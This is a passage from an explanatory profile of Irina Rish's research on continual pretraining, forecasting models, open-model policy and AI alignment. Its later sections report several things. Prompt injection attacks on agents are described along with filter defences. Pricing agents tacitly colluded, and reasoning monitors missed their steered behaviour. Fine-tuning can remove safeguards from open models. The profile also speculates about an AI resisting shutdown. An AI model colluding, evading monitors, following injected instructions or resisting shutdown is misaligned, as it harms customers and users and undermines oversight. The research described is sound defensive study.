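All the updated models had first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mainly English collection from 2020. They then trained on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or about 200 billion tokens of German web text. Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. They tested models with 405 million parameters on both the English and German updates, and models with 9.6 billion parameters on the English update only. The larger models ran on 1,656 of Summit's GPUs, with each copy split across 24 GPUs.

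The table gives the final losses, where lower is better.

| Model and new data | Method | Old data | New data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, English | No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Full retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
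| 9.6 billion, English | No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Full retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The effect is clearest with German. Without replay, the update raised the small model's loss on the Pile from 2.17 to 3.56. Even 1% replay prevented about half of that increase, and with 25% the loss rose only to 2.33. With 50% replay, the model did slightly better on average than with full retraining, but it learned less German than with 25%.

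The English update used half as many tokens as full retraining, and the German one used 40% as many. The savings would grow with every further update. If five equally large datasets arrived one after another, a developer who retrained from scratch each time would process fifteen datasets' worth of text (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), while one who only updated the model would process five. This assumes that the method keeps working over many updates, but Ibrahim and colleagues mostly studied a single update.

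Updating matched full retraining more closely on loss than on some abilities. On a set of standard benchmarks, the large model updated with replay averaged 47.7%, against 48.0% for the retrained one. But on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions with four choices each, it scored 28.8% against 37.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the updated model did barely better than chance. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little data, and they mention a later project that used the same techniques and improved its MMLU score. They trained each model only once, so random variation between training runs may also have contributed to the gap.

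They also found that raising the learning rate does some damage even when the data stays the same. The loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when they continued training on the Pile, compared with 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama. They therefore tried schedules that raise the rate only once, lower it to a moderate level and hold it there. To release a model, a developer copies it and lowers the rate for the copy, while the next update starts from the original. With three portions of SlimPajama in a row, this worked about as well as the usual schedule. They had not yet tried it on data that changed.

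Other developers soon used similar methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models on six trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its other language abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this an application of their techniques.

In a 2025 follow-up, Thérien and colleagues studied continual pretraining in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A second follow-up, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), by Istabrak Abbes, Gopeshh Subbaraj and co-authors including Rish, returned to Meta-Experience Replay, her group's 2018 method for aligning the gradients of old and new examples. It applied the method to models of up to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn, then Arabic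 and Japanese in a longer version, with 100 billion tokens of each language.

The group could keep all the old examples on disk, so the main limit was no longer storage but computing power. Every 500 batches, the procedure moved the weights only a tenth of the way from their earlier values to their new ones, which took almost no computation. Replaying old examples and moving the weights only partway both reduced forgetting.

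In this study, replayed text was added to the new text, so a 50% share doubled the computation needed for each step. The group could therefore compare using extra computing power for replay with using it for a larger model. Replay was the better use up to a share of 25%, but going from 25% to 50% helped less than enlarging the model. This is consistent with the 2024 result, where 50% replay gave the best average loss, because replay required no extra computation there.

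### Images, Hindi and forecasts

The Summit award also supported Robin, a suite of vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. The group combined existing language models, such as Pythia and Mistral, with image encoders, such as CLIP, to see which combinations worked best. Kshitij Gupta and Daniel Kaplan presented the project, and Alexis Roger led related work on the ethics of such models.

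Ayush Kaushal presented Hi-NOLIN, a Hindi-English language model from Nolano.ai, the company Rish co-founded. The company billed it as the first of its kind. Kaushal and Tejas Vaidhya also worked with Rish there on compressing models to use less memory and run faster. The models in the 2025 replay study came from their Spectra suite, which includes some models whose weights take only three values.

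Lag-Llama forecasts time series, such as electricity use or air pollution. According to *Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok and colleagues, 2023), Arjun Ashok led the project and Kashif Rasul, then at Morgan Stanley, wrote the code for the architecture. Rish helped conceive the research direction and raised the funding.

For each point in time, the model receives earlier values from the same series, for example from an hour, a day, a week and a quarter before. These are the "lags" in its name. It also receives the date and time, which help it distinguish hourly data from monthly data. It outputs a probability distribution for the next value. To look further ahead, the program draws a value from that distribution, adds it to the series and repeats. A hundred simulated futures show how uncertain the forecast is.

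Rasul and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when the forecast is further from the actual value, and the second lowers it when the forecast is more spread out. If the actual value is 12, a forecast of exactly 10 scores 2, while a forecast that gives 8 and 12 equal chances scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the actual value is 10, the first forecast scores 0 and the second still scores 1.

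They tested the model on seven datasets it had not seen in training, against thirteen methods that had been trained on each dataset separately. Without further training, Lag-Llama had an average rank of 6.7, better than eight of the thirteen. After fine-tuning on each dataset, its average rank was 2.8, compared with 5.0 for the best competing method. Ranks don't measure the size of the errors. On a dataset of computing requests, the untuned model's error was six times that of the best competing method, and fine-tuning eliminated the gap. On a dataset of air pollution in Beijing, even the fine-tuned model's error was more than twice that of the best method.

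Each model in the study trained on a single GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, so this kind of research did not need a supercomputer. The lab calls Lag-Llama the first open-source foundation model for time-series forecasting, and Rish said it immediately attracted a lot of attention. Larger companies soon overtook it. Google, Salesforce and Amazon released forecasting models in 2024, and in Amazon's own tests its Chronos models were clearly more accurate than Lag-Llama on unseen datasets.

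### The case for open models

In her slide deck *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*, Rish quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who expected most of the benefits of AI to go to "whoever has the biggest computer". She notes that companies own most of the computing power and that the gap between them and universities keeps widening. She wants an international collaboration to build powerful, safe models and release them, so that the most advanced AI isn't concentrated in a few large companies.

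When a listener at the keynote asked whether citizens could pool their own GPUs instead, she said slow connections between distant machines make ordinary training impractical. She thought mixture-of-experts models might suit such a network better. For now, her plan depends on large shared machines, and therefore on governments willing to pay for them.

She also argues that openness helps research, because many people can study the strengths and weaknesses of the same model. Her group's work supports this. The 2025 replay study needed models of the same family at four sizes, which came from an open suite. Ibrahim and colleagues built on EleutherAI's training code and published versions of most of their models from different stages of training.

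But some of this research needs more than the weights. Replay requires the original training data, which the developers of many open models don't release. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the model itself could generate substitute text, but they had not tested this.

The main objection to releasing weights is that a developer cannot take them back. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs on its own servers, it can change the model or switch it off, but it cannot do either to copies that people have downloaded.

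Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can overwrite that behaviour, just as German overwrote English in the experiments above. Someone who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to replay the examples that taught them. Further training can also add abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the company's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, as Radar Digital reports. So tests before release can't cover everything others might later train an open model to do.

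These objections are weak against the models Rish has released so far, which were small even for their time, but stronger against her long-term goal of open models that are "increasingly more powerful". Developers could get some of the research benefit with less risk by giving selected outsiders access to a closed model. But then the company would decide who may study it, and Rish wants to avoid that kind of control. The disagreement is partly about whether misuse by many people is a greater danger than the concentration of power in a few firms.

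It is also unclear how much openness reduces that concentration. Rish said in the keynote that GPT-3 had much the same architecture as GPT-2 and owed its abilities to scale. By that reasoning, a company with more computing power can take a recipe that a university publishes and train a larger, more capable model than the university can.

If 10^26 operations are enough for most of Anthropic's recent models, as the company has indicated, public supercomputers are closer to the frontier than many people assumed. Some proposed international agreements would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that only large, monitored computing clusters could use them to build dangerous systems. backslashN worries that if such systems need less computing power, smaller, unmonitored groups could build them too. A commenter on backslashN's post replied that Anthropic's statement covers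 most of its models, and that the most capable ones may have used more.

In late 2026, the best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. Users therefore have alternatives to the leading American companies, as Rish hoped, but well-funded firms built these models rather than university groups using public supercomputers.

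## What does she think about AGI, alignment and the risks of AI?

On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2022, Rish argued that people should use AI to extend their abilities instead of treating it as something to control and regulate. She thought a hybrid of human and machine intelligence was a better goal than an AI smarter than humans, according to the show's summary of the episode, *Prof. IRINA RISH* (2022). One example she gave was technology that tracks people's mental states and helps them understand themselves. She described transhumanism as a symbiosis with technology that could benefit both.

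A year later she put more weight on autonomy. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a short talk at an AI alignment workshop, Rish (2023) recalled that her research programme had begun four years earlier, when "we were all very excited about building AGI as soon as possible" and people talked much less about safety. She still wanted broad, useful systems that people "do not have to babysit". The open question for her was how to make them reasonably safe too. This doesn't contradict what she said in 2022, because a person could use such a system as an extension of their mind. But the less people supervise a system, the less its safety can rest on the hybrid picture.

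In her April 2024 keynote, Rish defined AGI as a system that generalizes to tasks far outside its training distribution. It should be able to learn go, then chess, then the violin, and also buy groceries, but it doesn't have to beat the human champion at go. Her definition leaves out consciousness and personality, which some people consider essential. She said she was also following OpenAI's definition, from which she took the requirements that the system be autonomous, handle many tasks and do useful work. OpenAI's charter is stricter, since it requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

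She used an analogy from linear algebra to illustrate how continual learning might lead to AGI. In a space with 100 dimensions, 100 suitable vectors are enough to build every other vector as a weighted sum. If the world consists of a finite number of elementary procedures, an agent that keeps learning could eventually collect them all and recombine them for any new task. She stressed that this was only an analogy. In linear algebra, the rule for combining vectors is known in advance, whereas an agent would also have to learn how to combine the procedures.

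Since the keynote, her CERC in Autonomous AI Lab has taken up more specific safety problems. It now lists recent work on defending AI agents against malicious instructions and on collusion between agents that make market decisions.

### Caution without fear

Rish takes her motto from "The Gentle Seduction", a science fiction story by Marc Stiegler. As she retold it in the keynote, the main character's mind travels the galaxy and learns what happened to other civilizations when they reached the singularity. Some moved too fast and too carelessly, and it ended badly. In others, governments were so scared of the dangers that they stifled progress, and those civilizations slowly died out. Only those that proceeded with caution but without fear survived. At the 2023 workshop, she had called the story a blueprint for the post-singularity future, and it was already among the references for the 2022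 podcast.

Rish was responding to calls for a pause, such as the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rish told her audience that she was involved in AI Optimism, a movement started after the letter by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI. She said its members wanted people to be able to use AI and contribute to it without overly strict regulation. They also thought that stopping progress might be as dangerous as the outcomes that worried others. Rish also saw dangers in completely uncontrolled development.

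Belrose and Pope use "optimism" to mean a belief that alignment is easy, together with some political and ethical values. Their essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Rish recommended their writing, but in the keynote she talked about the values and gave no probability of her own. She also described alignment as a field with no formal definition and many open questions, which doesn't suggest she thinks it is easy. Her group wasn't unanimous. She joked that Ethan Caballero, who had designed the "AGI is coming" T-shirt, had a new version in mind that said "extinction from AI risk is coming".

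The optimists argue, among other things, that neural networks are "white boxes" because researchers can inspect every weight. A critic replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having the weights is still very far from understanding what goes on inside. The critic agreed that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but thought slow progress in interpretability undermined that hope.

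Rish's December 2023 scaling workshop brought together several sides of this dispute. Its *Panel* page lists Rish, Belrose, Tegmark, Nick Bostrom, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila. Bengio had signed the pause letter too, which argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that they should use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. He has since discussed the case for universal, international regulation on the podcast The Most Interesting People I Know, and explained there why reading more about existential risk made him more concerned. Tegmark's research includes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. If safety depends on proofs or on much better interpretability, developers may need more time than they have while racing each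 other.

The letter did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general, so Stiegler's stagnating civilizations are a poor comparison for it. They are a better objection to an indefinite ban.

Whether a pause is justified depends mostly on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 1%, the optimists' own figure, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million more deaths. A pause that removed the whole risk would then be justified for up to 13 years, and one that removed only a tenth of it for up to 16 months. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for an effective pause, and the possibility that less careful developers would take the lead, which would weaken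 it. Rish's argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, which can't be estimated from the story.

A listener at the keynote asked how society should decide whether to spend trillions of dollars on training models instead of on trains or nuclear fusion. Rish said she had no good answer, though scaling laws might eventually show that further spending wasn't worth it. Without regulation, the companies with the most money make that decision, and she worries about their power. But strict rules could increase that power if only large companies can afford to comply.

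### Safer agents that still work

At the 2023 workshop, Rish said that researchers should develop safety and capabilities together. Her main example is forecasting, because a scaling law can predict a model's alignment as well as its performance. She distinguished methods that require access to a training run, such as checking for early oscillations in the loss, from methods that need only a system's measured behaviour. Outsiders need the second kind because companies rarely let them watch a model train.

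Her lab's research on AI agents is a more direct test. An attacker can hide instructions in emails and web pages, and an agent that reads them may follow those instructions instead of the user's. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), with Rish as the fifth of eight authors, placed two language models between an agent and its tools as filters. The Minimizer removes private information from the agent's requests if the tool doesn't need it. The Sanitizer rewrites whatever the tool returns and leaves out suspected instructions. Neither filter requires retraining the agent.

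These are the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The figures for CaMeL, a rival defence that runs the agent's actions through a restricted interpreter, come from its developers.

| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
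| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both filters | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer made the agent both safer and more useful under attack. Without an attack, it lowered the share of tasks the agent solved by about nine percentage points, although the spreads across runs overlap. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the defended agent repeatedly did worse, and found that the Sanitizer had removed necessary information in only two. On another benchmark, τ-bench, the Sanitizer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 56% to zero, and the agent solved more tasks with it, even when nobody attacked. Adding the Minimizer made the agent much less useful and gave no measurable extra protection on AgentDojo.

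The abstract reports perfect security on all four benchmarks, but 16% of attacks still succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the benchmark, which puts attackers' tools into the agent's toolset and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%.

They then built stronger attacks. Some disguised the instructions as harmless data, and in the last stage a language model kept revising its attacks in response to the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 30% of attacks eventually got past the Sanitizer, compared with 75.5% for PromptArmor, a rival filter. Existing attacks had never succeeded against the Sanitizer on the same tasks.

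So Rish is right that one piece of research can improve both safety and usefulness. But safety may not improve as fast as capability, because a more capable language model can also be a more capable attacker. The study also assumes that the user is honest and the tools are secure, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn developers against relying on such defences without understanding these limits.

### Networks that wait for input

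Another reason Rish worries less about current systems is that they lack the constant internal activity of a brain. Neurons in a brain never stop sending messages, even during sleep, and neither do those of a larval zebrafish, but a transformer computes only when it receives input. At the 2023 workshop, Rish said that without this activity, networks were "much less capable of doing things on their own", though she added that this was just an opinion.

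Ordinary software can supply much of the missing activity. In the study of the two filters, a program prompts the model for an action, runs the tool it selects, returns the result and repeats this until the model indicates that the task is complete. The model does nothing between calls, but the whole system can act for a long time, using the growing text as its memory.

An experiment with market agents shows that such a loop can also produce behaviour nobody asked for. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) appears to be the work on collusion that Rish's lab lists. Its corresponding author is Matthew Riemer, who also led her group's 2018 study of replay. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model each ran a firm and set its price every round for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, and customers bought more from the firm with the lower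 price. The opening prices were within five cents of the competitive level.

The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose above that level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit was 22.30 per firm and monopoly profit was 33.75. When the instructions were only to maximize profit, each firm made 27.36 on average. That is 5.06 above competitive profit, out of the 11.45 between competitive and monopoly profit, so the gain was 0.44.

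| Setting | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | $1.473 | 0 |
| Monopoly | $1.925 | 1 |
| Told to maximize profit | $1.669 | 0.44 |
| Also told that behaviour is monitored | $1.619 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 |
| Internally steered towards competition | $1.494 | 0.01 |

The models kept prices well above the competitive level without communicating directly, being told to collude, or needing any internal activity between rounds. People started the program and gave the models a goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would start anything by itself. But developers routinely give agents goals and run them in loops, which makes Rish's distinction less reassuring in practice.

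The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that collusion persists when people tell the agents to avoid it. With that instruction, the average price rose almost to the monopoly level, but the profit gain was low and its confidence interval included zero. The models seem to have priced badly, which hurt both customers and firms. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the problem may partly be that a small model handled the instruction poorly.

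The researchers also tested whether reading a model's reasoning reveals collusion. They changed the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, using directions derived from earlier rounds that had pushed the market towards collusion or competition. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the change. Another model that read the written reasoning rated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and none of seven judges tracked the change. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore miss a large change in its behaviour. This result applies to artificially altered models, though. When the researchers openly told agents to collude, the reasoning reflected it.

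The paper concludes that before firms let their agents make market decisions, they should have to show through behavioural tests that the agents compete. This is stricter than most of what Rish said in the keynote, and it's unclear whether she supports it. It gives "caution" one concrete meaning, which is a requirement tied to a particular use and a measured harm rather than a general halt to AI development.

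Rish also wants to build the internal activity that she thinks current networks lack. In the keynote, she suggested that treating networks as constantly active dynamical systems might improve their agency. She also discussed the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that intelligence develops because an organism must keep itself in a stable state to avoid injury or death. An AI built on that principle would have a reason to protect itself, and perhaps to resist being switched off. If idle networks are safer, success in this research would remove some of that safety.

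### Whose values?

In the keynote, Rish described asking an older vision-language model, MAGMA, whether to help an old lady cross the road. It answered no, because she was a burden to society. Rish said her group's newer system no longer gave that answer, and suggested using human feedback to teach such models values, as developers already do with language models.

The CERC-AAI Lab lists two papers on the problem. *Aligning MAGMA by Few-Shot Learning and Finetuning* (2022), by J. C. Layoun, Alexis Roger and Rish, grew out of a project in her scaling course. The title refers to two remedies, giving the model a few examples of good behaviour and training it further. Roger, Esma Aïmeur and Rish followed it with *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, which they presented at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy. Rish has also asked whether larger models need fewer examples to learn how to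 behave. If they do, alignment would get easier with scale, at least for behaviour that the examples cover.

Both remedies require someone to decide which answers are good. Rish said that whenever she introduces alignment in class as agreement with human values, a student asks whose values she means. Her suggestion starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *On What Matters* that the best versions of three rival approaches to ethics support the same rules. Roughly, the first approach favours rules that everyone could rationally will, the second rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third rules that would make things go best.

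This looked to Rish like "invariant risk minimization on ethics", after a machine learning method her group had tried to improve in 2021. In her analogy, the ethical theories are the environments, and the principles that hold in all of them are the invariant features. She acknowledged that the problem might not be solvable, but thought it was worth trying to solve.

The analogy is imperfect because photographs come with correct labels (everyone agrees that the animal on the beach is a cow), while ethical theories can disagree about whether an act is wrong. A simple theory that counts only consequences may approve of killing one person to save five, but a theory based on rights may forbid it. Looking for common ground would keep the easy cases, such as helping the old lady, and wouldn't resolve the hard ones. Parfit dealt with disagreement partly by revising the theories, but the machine learning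 method takes its environments as given.

A further difficulty is that ethical theories could agree because the people who wrote them shared a prejudice, and comparing the theories would not reveal it. Similarly, her own research on invariance with Ahuja and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass the invariance test in every environment and still rely on the background.
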